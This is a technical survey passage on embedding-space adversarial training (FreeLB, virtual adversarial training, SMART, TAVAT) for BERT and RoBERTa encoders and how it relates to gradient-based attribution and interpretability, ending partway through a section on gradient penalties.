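# Embedding-space adversarial training of BERT-era text encoders and its effects on representations

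## Text encoders, embedding perturbations and the meaning of interpretability

Embedding-space adversarial training is a way of training neural networks that process text. Before each weight update, an algorithm shifts the numbers that represent the input words in the direction that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the shifted input. Between about 2017 and 2023, researchers applied the technique to many text encoders, the family of networks that includes BERT and its successor RoBERTa, mainly because it made them somewhat more accurate on standard tests. Some also reported or assumed that it made the networks easier to interpret. Judging that claim requires knowing roughly how an encoder turns a sentence into a prediction, and deciding what "interpret" means.

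### One sentence through an encoder

A text encoder turns a sequence of tokens into one vector per token. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the encoder that most later work starts from. Suppose a BERT model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the review is "I hate the movie".

The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. These four words are common enough to be single tokens, but the model would split a rare word into several pieces. BERT then adds a special classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator at the end, making six tokens. Each token has its own learned vector, the token embedding, which has 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original models (BERT-base). The model adds to this a vector for the token's position and another that marks which of two input sentences the token belongs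 to. The first layer therefore receives a grid of six by 768 numbers, in which the vector for "hate" does not yet hold any information about "movie".

Twelve layers follow. In each one, self-attention replaces every token's vector with a weighted mixture of vectors computed from all the tokens, to the left and to the right. To get the weights, the layer computes a matching score for each pair of tokens from their vectors, then rescales the scores so that each token's weights sum to one. Each layer of BERT-base has twelve attention heads, which compute separate weightings in parallel. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A layer's output vectors are its hidden representations. After one layer, the vector in the "hate" position already contains some information about the other words, and after twelve it may have rather little to do with "hate".

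Classification directly uses only one of the six final vectors, the one at the CLS position. A classifier layer multiplies this vector by a small matrix with one row per label and converts the results into probabilities.

BERT's weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues trained the model on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. It learned to predict 15% of the tokens, most of them replaced by a mask token, and whether one sentence followed another in the source text. In fine-tuning, training continues on labelled examples of the target task and updates every weight, including those in the embedding table. Devlin and colleagues note that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without perturbations is the baseline for nearly every comparison in this field.

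### Why researchers shift embeddings and not words

Adversarial training began with images. A pixel's brightness is a number, so adding a tiny amount to every pixel can change a network's answer while the photograph looks the same to a viewer. Words can't be changed this gradually, because each enters a network as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one at the word's place in the vocabulary. No valid one-hot vector lies a thousandth of the way from "hate" to "dislike". In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) gave this as their reason for perturbing the continuous word embeddings instead of the words.

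Real edits to text have further drawbacks. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that the smallest possible edit changes a whole character or word, which readers notice more easily than a change in pixels. An edit can also change the correct answer, since "I love the movie" is one word away from our example. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) considered it unclear how to build label-preserving replacements without human checks.

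Miyato and colleagues worked with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. They had to rescale the embeddings to a standard size because the model could otherwise learn embeddings so large that a perturbation of fixed size would have little effect. FreeLB applied the idea to BERT and RoBERTa without the rescaling. It perturbs the token embeddings but not the position or sentence vectors.

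A shifted embedding usually corresponds to no real word. The vocabulary occupies 30,000 isolated points in a space of 768 dimensions, so a small arbitrary shift from "hate" almost never lands on another one. Because an attacker who can only type text cannot produce such an input, Miyato and colleagues offered the method purely as a regulariser, a way to keep the model from overfitting its training data, and not as a defence. Zhu and colleagues also set security aside in favour of accuracy on new examples, but they call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no text could produce. Their claim seems right about the directions in which the adversary can move an embedding, but doubtful about the distance. Swapping "hate" for "love" moves the embedding all the way from one word to another, which is farther than a small limit on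 the shift allows. Word-substitution adversarial training, in which the model learns from real texts with words replaced to fool it, is therefore a different method, and results for one do not automatically hold for the other.

### The min-max objective

Formally, the encoder's weights θ should solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)$$

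Here X is the grid of token embeddings for a training sentence, y is its correct label, and f is the encoder together with its classifier. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to y. The perturbation δ has the same shape as X. In FreeLB its size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the radius ε limits the total perturbation to the sentence, whether it is concentrated on one token or spread over all of them.

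The inner step of the formula holds the weights fixed and looks for the δ within radius ε that maximizes the loss. The outer step then holds that δ fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at X + δ. The two steps repeat for each batch, and when ε is zero the procedure reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practical algorithms approximate it with one or a few gradient steps. Virtual adversarial training replaces the label y with the model's own prediction on the unperturbed text, so it can also learn from unlabelled text.

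Adversarial training relies on the correct label staying the same everywhere within the radius. A person can check this for photographs by looking at them, but can't do the same for shifted embeddings. Zhu and colleagues simply assume that a small enough δ preserves the meaning.

In practice, the main benefit of the objective was higher accuracy. This was surprising because adversarial training in image recognition tends to reduce accuracy on clean inputs, by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet (two standard image collections) in the results that Zhu and colleagues cite. With text, Miyato and colleagues used virtual adversarial training to cut the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The gain varied by task. The score rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE, a small test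 of whether one sentence follows from another, but fell slightly on the paraphrase task MRPC. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show what changed inside the encoder.

### Explaining a prediction with gradients

The usual algorithms for the inner step rely on the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token embeddings. A popular family of explanations starts from the same derivative, usually taken of a class's output score S instead of the loss. This shared ingredient is a good reason to suspect that adversarial training changes how explanations look. For token i, write

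$$g_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the token's embedding. In BERT-base this is a vector of 768 numbers, and each gives the rate at which the score changes as one coordinate of the embedding moves. A reader wants one number per word, though. An attribution supplies it: a score for each token that is meant to show how much the token contributed to the prediction. As *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) explains, this takes some scheme for combining the coordinates, and the choice of scheme turns out to matter a good deal.

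Token saliency uses the length of the gradient vector:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \|g_i\|_2$$

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, introduced gradients of this kind as explanations for text, plotting the absolute value for each coordinate. In their example "I hate the movie", the word "hate" stood out in all three recurrent networks they tried. The method worked less well on a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Their simplest network correctly rated this sentence very negative, but saliency was high only on the second clause, which the network rated positive on its own. The first clause must therefore have determined the rating, although the saliency map did not show this.

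Gradient-times-input takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself:

$$\text{GxI}_i = g_i \cdot x_i$$

The product of the gradient and the embedding has a sign, so a token can count for or against a label. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes this product from the gradient alone. The gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the embedding moved, while the product is an attempt to measure what the word actually present contributes. Bastings and Filippova would reserve the term "saliency" for the product, but Li and colleagues had already used it for the gradient's magnitude, and both usages survive.

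Either score can fail when the model is very sure of itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency and gradient-times-input both give x no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline input B to the real input X:

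$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 g_i\big(B+\alpha(X-B)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the change in output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

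Completeness and a few similar axioms single out integrated gradients within its class of methods, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class and the path in advance. The method also requires choosing a baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings, and others use a row of mask tokens. Neither is a natural "absence of text", and they can give very different attributions.

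### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Authors who write that adversarial training makes an encoder more interpretable may have any of four things in mind.

One meaning of interpretability is that a person can read the perturbation as words. If an algorithm lets the embedding of "hate" move only towards the embeddings of other words, a person can describe the perturbation as, say, a push towards "love". This does not make it any clearer how the model arrived at the label "negative".

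Another meaning of interpretability concerns hidden representations. Researchers can train a probe, often a small classifier, to recover properties such as parts of speech or the sentence's grammatical tree from a layer's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but later layers may not use it.

The remaining two are properties of attributions, and people often confuse them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing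 to do with how the model decided. They therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement entirely, since people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

Agreement with words that human annotators marked is thus evidence of plausibility only. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports a trade-off between agreement with annotators and one standard measure of faithfulness for explanations that score pairs of text spans. However, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness for explanations that language models write in prose, though the sample was small and another language model judged plausibility.

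Measuring faithfulness is hard because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. A common substitute is the deletion test, which removes or masks tokens in order of attribution and records how the prediction changes. A known weakness of this test is that the altered text is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) created a ground truth for testing attribution methods by adding training examples in which invented tokens determined the label. BERT trained on the mixture scored almost 100% on test texts where only those tokens indicated the label, while a model trained without the added examples scored 50%, which confirmed that BERT had learned the shortcut. A faithful attribution should then rank the planted tokens at the top. Across nine combinations of dataset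 and shortcut, token saliency ranked between 87% and 100% of them there, compared with between 29% and 59% for gradient-times-input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did no better than gradient-times-input, though on one dataset switching to a mask-token baseline raised its result from 59% to 99%.

For an LSTM, the order was roughly reversed: gradient-times-input was perfect on the simplest shortcuts, and token saliency was often near 50%. These results come from single training runs and artificial cues, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, if an attribution method can be faithful for one network and poor for another, its performance on ordinarily fine-tuned BERT may not carry over to adversarially trained BERT.

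An attribution can be stable without being faithful. The two are easy to confuse here because adversarial training aims to make models react less to small shifts. In *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on image classifiers, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) want attributions to change little when the input barely changes. But an attribution that always marked the first word would be perfectly stable. Jacovi and Goldberg regard stability checks as better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

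Sundararajan and colleagues noted that it is hard to separate the behaviour of a model from the behaviour of the attribution method. This also makes it difficult to compare two differently trained encoders. Suppose token saliency for "I hate the movie" is scattered over all four words after ordinary fine-tuning but concentrated on "hate" after adversarial training. The second encoder may rely more on "hate", or both may rely on it equally and only the gradient may have become less noisy.

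## How FreeLB, virtual adversarial training and SMART compute perturbations

Every practical method for the inner step replaces the true loss near the input with a simpler approximation. A linear approximation is enough to raise the loss on the correct label, and it requires only one gradient. Virtual adversarial training and SMART instead aim to change the model's own prediction as much as possible. The gradient of that objective is zero at the unperturbed input, so these methods have to use curvature.

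### One gradient step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the grid of token embeddings X. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(X+\delta)\approx L(X)+\langle g,\delta\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add them up". Among all perturbations of length ε, the one parallel to g makes this sum largest:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad \text{rise in loss}\approx\varepsilon\|g\|$$

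Miyato and colleagues took this single step in their experiments with LSTM text classifiers. They then treated δ as a constant and trained the weights on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at X + δ.

Take a text of two tokens with two numbers each, and suppose the rows of the gradient are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The length of g is √(9 + 16) = 5. With ε = 0.1, the formula multiplies every entry by 0.1/5 = 0.02, so the rows of δ are (0.06, 0) and (0, 0.08). To first order the loss rises by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5, which is ε times the length of g. The second token gets the larger share of the radius because its gradient is longer. (The row lengths, 3 and 4, are also the token saliencies of the two tokens, if one computes saliency from the loss.)

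A random perturbation of the same length would have much less effect, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to g, so ⟨g, δ⟩ is close to zero. When Miyato and colleagues compared the two on IMDB reviews, random noise lowered the error rate only from 7.39% to 7.20%, while the gradient step lowered it to 6.21%.

Their perturbations were also fairly small compared with the input. A radius of 5 worked well on IMDB, where the average review has 239 words. Each word's embedding has 256 coordinates, rescaled to a variance of one, so an average review has a norm of about 250, and the perturbation is about 2% of that.

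### Several steps, and how FreeLB reuses them

The straight line is only reliable close to X. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss despite its name, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π projects δ back into the ball of radius ε. It shrinks δ to length ε if δ is longer than that and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

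In the example, let α = 0.08 and start from zero. The first step gives the rows (0.048, 0) and (0, 0.064). Suppose the gradient at this point has rows (4, 0) and (0, 3). The second step then gives (0.112, 0) and (0, 0.112). Together these rows have length 0.158, which is outside the ball, so the projection shrinks each row to length 0.071. The two tokens end up with equal shares, whereas the single step favoured the second token.

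Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole encoder, which is expensive for a large model. However, the backward pass that produces the gradient for δ can also produce the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Standard PGD training throws the weight gradients from the intermediate steps away. FreeLB, short for "Free Large-Batch", averages them and updates the weights once at the end:

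```
δ ← random; each entry uniform between −ε/√N and ε/√N   (N = number of entries)
G ← 0
repeat K times:
    loss ← L(f(X + δ), y)
    G ← G + (gradient of loss for the weights θ) / K
    g ← gradient of loss for δ            (same backward pass)
    δ ← project(δ + α·g/‖g‖, ε)
θ ← θ − (learning rate)·G
```

The result resembles training on a batch K times larger, containing K perturbed copies of each text. An earlier "free" method, FreeAT, updates the weights after every ascent step. Zhu and colleagues object that each δ is then out of date, because it was computed for weights that have since changed.

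FreeLB never uses the unperturbed text in the weight update, unlike the method of Miyato and colleagues. The first of the K copies carries only random noise, because no ascent step has happened yet. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 on four of the GLUE tasks and K = 3 on four others, so this copy supplies half or a third of the averaged gradient. The last ascent step has no effect, because nothing uses the final δ.

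The published settings suggest that the radius ε mostly sets the amount of initial noise, while α limits how far the ascent steps can move the perturbation. The random start has a typical length of ε/√3. On MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best settings were ε = 0.2, α = 0.1 and K = 2, so the start is about 0.115 long. The ascent step adds 0.1 in a nearly perpendicular direction, for a total length of about 0.15. This is well inside the ball of radius 0.2, so the projection doesn't change it. The same is true for all eight tasks. On the film-review task SST-2 (ε = 0.6, α = 0.1), the random part is about 0.35 long and the adversarial part only 0.1. The adversarial part probably still accounts for most of the increase in loss, since it lines up with the gradient.

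Later researchers found that FreeLB searched too narrowly. Goyal and colleagues describe a variant, FreeLB++, with a larger radius and more steps. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) reports that FreeLB++ resisted word-replacement attacks better than defences published years after FreeLB.

Dropout complicates FreeLB's repeated ascent steps. During fine-tuning, it switches off a random selection of RoBERTa's units in every forward pass, so each step would attack a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same selection for all K passes. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, RoBERTa-large scored 67.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.3 with FreeLB and fresh dropout, and 71.1 with FreeLB and fixed dropout. Fixing the dropout accounted for about half of the total gain on CoLA. The RTE scores were 85.6, 87.1 and 88.1, respectively.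 All scores are medians of five runs, which varied by more than a point.

On the GLUE test server, FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 but RoBERTa-large's only from 88.5 to 88.8. The RoBERTa scores come from ensembles, with seven FreeLB models voting on each task, so they are weak evidence of how FreeLB affects a single encoder.

FreeLB needs K forward and K backward passes per update, or two to three times as many as ordinary fine-tuning in these experiments. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan et al., 2020) gives the number as 1 + S, where S is the number of ascent steps. The two counts agree if S includes only the K − 1 ascents that influence the weights.

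### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that changes the model's prediction most. Write $p_k$ for the probability that the model gives to class k on the unperturbed text and $p_k(\delta)$ for its probability at X + δ. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\delta)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{p_k(\delta)}$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two predictions agree. It therefore has its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero, so the single-step formula would divide zero by zero.

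The next term of the expansion is the one that matters. Expanding $\log p_k(\delta)$ to second order and averaging over the classes gives

$$D(\delta)\approx-\,\delta^\top\sum_k p_k\nabla\log p_k\;-\;\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Big(\sum_k p_k\nabla^2\log p_k\Big)\delta$$

The first sum equals the gradient of $\sum_k p_k$. Since probabilities always add up to one, this gradient is zero. For the same reason, the second sum reduces to −F, where

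$$F=\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla\log p_k)(\nabla\log p_k)^\top,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

F is the Fisher information of the input, which *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) identifies as the matrix of second derivatives of D at zero. F describes how sharply the prediction changes in each direction. To second order, the worst perturbation of length ε points along u₁ or −u₁, where u₁ is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue λ₁, and produces a divergence of ½ε²λ₁.

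F is too large to compute directly. A 50-token text in BERT-base has 38,400 embedding coordinates, so F would have about 1.5 billion entries. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) instead uses power iteration, which finds the top eigenvector, u₁, by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector d by F. Any d is a sum of components along F's eigenvectors, and each multiplication scales each component by its eigenvalue. The component along u₁ grows fastest, so after enough rounds d points along u₁.

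The products Fd can be computed without forming F. For small ξ, the gradient of D at ξd is approximately ξFd, so one backward pass at ξd gives the direction of Fd.

```
p ← f(X), held constant
d ← random unit vector
repeat K times (usually once):
    g ← gradient of KL(p ‖ f(X + r)) for r, at r = ξd
    d ← g/‖g‖
δ ← ε·d, held constant
update θ to reduce L(f(X), y) + w·KL(p ‖ f(X + δ))
```

The random start moves the calculation off the flat point at δ = 0. It also almost certainly has some component along u₁, which the multiplication can amplify. A start exactly perpendicular to u₁ would never lead to u₁. For a text without a label, the algorithm leaves out the first term of the last line.

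The updates also treat δ as a constant, although it depends on the weights. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues tried to include this dependence, but they found its derivative volatile and got better results by ignoring it.

In Miyato and colleagues' image experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, extra rounds of power iteration did not lower the error rate, which was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They infer that λ₁ was much larger than the second eigenvalue, and warn that this may not hold for other models or data. A partial explanation is that the rank of F is at most the number of classes, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. Almost all of the 38,400 eigenvalues in the BERT example are therefore zero.

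With two classes, one round is exactly enough, at least within the second-order approximation. If z is the log-odds of the positive class and p its probability, then

$$F=p(1-p)\,(\nabla z)(\nabla z)^\top$$

This matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and multiplying it by any vector not orthogonal to ∇z gives a nonzero multiple of ∇z. The gradient of the ordinary loss is also a multiple of ∇z, whichever label is correct. So for positive-or-negative film reviews, the virtual and labelled methods push the embeddings along the same line. The labelled method uses the label to push towards the wrong answer, while the virtual method's direction along the line depends on its random start.

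If the rows of ∇z are again (3, 0) and (0, 4), and p = 0.9, then λ₁ = 0.09 × 25 = 2.25, and with ε = 0.1 the formula predicts a divergence of about 0.011. If z is linear nearby, the exact value is 0.013 for a push towards the negative label and 0.010 for a push away from it. When the model is more confident, at p = 0.99, the predicted divergence falls to about 0.001. The penalty therefore falls mainly on texts the model is unsure about. It also shrinks with the square of the radius, while the labelled method's rise in loss shrinks only in proportion to the radius.

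With one round, the method needs three backward passes per update. Miyato and colleagues estimate the total computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training.

Virtual adversarial training had mixed results on text. Its IMDB error rate of 5.91% was lower than the labelled method's 6.21%, but it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Some of the advantage probably came from those extra reviews, since random noise also worked better with them (6.78%) than without (7.20%). On the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the error rate rose from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suggest that the smoothness penalty on the unlabelled texts overwhelmed the few short labelled ones. Combining both methods reduced the error rate to 16.6%.

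### SMART

In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) applied virtual adversarial training to the fine-tuning of BERT and RoBERTa and added a second penalty that does not involve perturbations. They worried that a huge pretrained model would overfit a small dataset if fine-tuning changed it too aggressively.

The first penalty is the largest change in prediction that a perturbation can cause. SMART measures the change with the symmetrised KL divergence, which adds the divergences in both directions:

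$$\ell_s(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

SMART adds the divergences in both directions. Each has the same second-order term, ½δᵀFδ, so the leading term of the sum is δᵀFδ. The gradient at δ = 0 is still zero, so SMART starts from a little Gaussian noise. For tasks that predict a number, SMART uses the squared difference instead of the divergence.

FreeLB and virtual adversarial training limit the length of the whole perturbation δ. SMART instead limits its ∞-norm, so each coordinate can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others.

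The second penalty compares the model with its own recent past. At each update, the Bregman proximal term is the average of

$$\ell_s\big(f(X;\theta),\,f(X;\tilde\theta)\big)$$

over the training texts, where $\tilde\theta$ is a running average of earlier weights. It discourages the new model from giving different predictions on unperturbed texts from those of its recent predecessors. With the settings that Jiang and colleagues used, one update looks like this:

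```
δ ← Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ
g ← gradient of ℓs(f(X; θ), f(X + δ; θ)) for δ
δ ← δ + α·g/(largest absolute entry of g), each entry clipped to [−ε, ε]
θ ← one Adam step to reduce
      L(f(X; θ), y) + w·ℓs(f(X + δ; θ), f(X; θ)) + μ·ℓs(f(X; θ), f(X; θ_avg))
θ_avg ← (1 − β)·θ + β·θ_avg
```

The penalty needs the running average to affect an update that takes a single gradient step. If it compared θ only with the immediately preceding weights, it would start each update at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, and would not change the step. The average lags behind the current weights, so the gradient is generally nonzero.

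In SMART, the step size α is 0.001 and the radius ε is 0.00001. This combination is unusual because a full step is a hundred times longer than the radius. Any coordinate whose gradient is more than a few hundredths of the largest one overshoots the radius, and clipping sets it to ε or −ε, depending only on the sign of its gradient. In the example with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), both nonzero entries would end up equal.

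Jiang and colleagues tested each penalty alone, on the development sets of five GLUE tasks with BERT-base:

| Training | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 |
| Bregman term only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Perturbation penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Both (SMART) | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 |

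The MRPC figures are F1 scores, which penalize both missed paraphrases and false alarms, and the others are accuracies. On MNLI, the perturbation penalty alone produces 0.9 of the 1.1 points gained, and the Bregman term alone produces 0.3. On the much smaller RTE, the perturbation penalty alone produces all 7.7 points, but the Bregman term alone produces 7.3 without perturbing anything. The two seem to reduce the same overfitting. So if a SMART encoder differs from an ordinarily fine-tuned one, adversarial perturbations may not be the cause.

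With RoBERTa-large, SMART beat FreeLB on six of eight development sets. The clearest case was RTE, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 86.6, FreeAT 86.7, PGD 87.4, FreeLB 88.1 and SMART 92.0. FreeLB scored higher on CoLA, 71.1 to 70.6. On the GLUE test server, a single SMART model scored 88.4. The headline score of 89.9 also relied on multi-task training and some ensembling.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, kept the perturbation penalty but dropped the Bregman term. They judged the term computationally demanding and found it largely unnecessary if they trained the model normally before adding perturbations. They called the simplified method ALUM and used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning. With one ascent step, each update required two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass, and took more than twice as long as an ordinary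 update.

### Limits for each token in TAVAT

All the methods so far treat the sentence as one long list of numbers. In *TAVAT*, Li and Qiu (2020) wanted to allow larger perturbations for important tokens than for trivial ones. They also wanted to avoid starting from fresh noise for every batch, because the same word may have a similar harmful direction in different sentences.

For the second purpose, TAVAT keeps a table with one perturbation for each vocabulary token. When a token such as "hate" appears in a batch, its perturbation starts from the values stored by earlier batches. After K steps, the algorithm writes the new values back to the table.

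For the first purpose, TAVAT scales the perturbation of each token, $\eta^i$, by an index $n^i$. In the formulas of Li and Qiu, with $g^i$ as the gradient for token i, one step is

$$n^i=\frac{\|\eta^i_t\|}{\max_j\|\eta^j_t\|},\qquad \eta^i_{t+1}=n^i\cdot\frac{\eta^i_t+\alpha g^i}{\|g^i\|}$$

and a projection then limits the total length of all the $\eta^i$ together to ε. In their pseudocode, the division applies only to the gradient:

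$$\eta^i_{t+1}=n^i\left(\eta^i_t+\alpha\,\frac{g^i}{\|g^i\|}\right)$$

The rule widens existing differences between perturbations, because the index depends on the size of each token's existing perturbation. Li and Qiu explain the rule as giving tokens with larger gradients a larger bound, but neither the pseudocode nor the formula in the text does this. Suppose that the two tokens have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4), that their perturbations start at (0.02, 0) and (0, 0.04), and that α = 0.03. The indices are 0.5 and 1. By the pseudocode, the first token moves to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the second to 0.07, so the second perturbation goes from twice as long as the first to almost three times as long. A gradient of (300, 0) for the first token would not change this result, because the division removes the gradient's size. By the formula in the text, the larger gradient would make the first token's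 perturbation slightly smaller.

TAVAT adds a second perturbation for the whole sentence. It computes this perturbation as FreeLB does and projects it separately, so the total shift can be as long as 2ε. Despite its name (Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training), TAVAT uses the correct labels. Li and Qiu call the perturbed inputs "virtual" because they correspond to no real text.

Both additions helped on the RTE development set, where BERT-base scored 70.0 with neither, 72.5 with the table alone, 73.0 with the token scaling alone and 74.0 with both. TAVAT's abstract overstates the improvement on GLUE, from 78.3 to 80.9, because the first figure averages nine tasks and the second only eight. On the same eight tasks, ordinary fine-tuning scores 79.3, FreeLB 80.5 and TAVAT 80.9.

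### The methods side by side

| Method | What the perturbation should increase | Limit on the perturbation | Steps | Label needed to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Loss on the label | Length over the whole text | 1 | Yes |
| PGD | Loss on the label | Length over the whole text | K | Yes |
| FreeLB | Loss on the label | Length over the whole text | K (2 or 3 on GLUE) | Yes |
| Virtual adversarial training | KL divergence from the clean prediction | Length over the whole text | Usually 1 power iteration | No |
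| SMART | Symmetrised KL divergence, or squared difference | Each coordinate | 1 | No |
| TAVAT | Loss on the label | Length over the whole text, with scaling for each token | K | Yes |

The radii in different papers are hard to compare because the norms differ. SMART limits each coordinate of the perturbation to 0.00001, so for a 50-token text in BERT-base the whole perturbation has an L2 norm of at most 0.002. FreeLB's radii for RoBERTa-large on the eight GLUE tasks are around a hundred times larger, between 0.15 and 0.6.

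With a perturbation that small, it is not obvious how SMART's perturbation penalty can matter. The penalty's leading term is at most λ₁ times the squared length of δ, so λ₁ would have to be about 2,600 to add even 0.01 to the loss before weighting. λ₁ may be that large for some texts. Dropout is another possible explanation. If the clean and perturbed passes switch off different units, their predictions differ even without a perturbation, and the penalty reduces that difference instead. The ablation can't separate these two explanations because it removes the whole penalty.

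ALUM uses the same radius and step size as SMART, and its published pseudocode does not normalise the gradient. Near δ = 0, the gradient is about Fδ, so a step of 0.001 times the gradient hardly changes the initial noise unless λ₁ is in the hundreds or more. R3F, a method by Aghajanyan and colleagues, omits the ascent and trains against random noise alone.

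## What the training objectives do to input gradients

Adversarial training and token saliency use much the same gradient, so we can work out in theory how the training should affect saliency. The predicted effect depends on the shape of the region the perturbation is confined to, and for the most common text methods it is less encouraging than the results on images.

### The gradient penalty inside the objective

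The single-step method relies on the approximation that a small perturbation δ raises the loss by ⟨g, δ⟩, where g is the loss gradient. For a ball of radius ε in any norm, the largest such rise is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\langle g,\delta\rangle=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*,\qquad \|g\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\langle g,\delta\rangle$$

The quantity ‖g‖\* is the dual norm of whichever norm defines the ball. To first order, adversarial training therefore minimises

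$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(X),y)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*\big]$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large gradients. For image networks, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) attributes an essential part of their vulnerability to this first-order effect, so the approximation captures something real.

Write $g_i$ for the gradient at token i. If the bound applies to the whole text, as in FreeLB, the dual norm is the root of the summed squares of the token gradients:

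$$\|g\|_*=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\|g_i\|_2^2}$$

If each token has its own bound, the adversary can point every token's perturbation along that token's gradient and use the full radius each time. The penalty is then the plain sum of the lengths:

$$\|g\|_*=\textstyle\sum_i\|g_i\|_2$$

If each coordinate of the perturbation is bounded separately, as in SMART, the same reasoning gives the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates.

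The difference matters for how a gradient spreads over a sentence. Take two tokens with two embedding coordinates each:

| Gradient rows | Token gradient sizes | Bound on whole text | Bound on each token | Bound on each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 3 and 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| (5, 0) and (0, 0) | 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 4) and (0, 0) | 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

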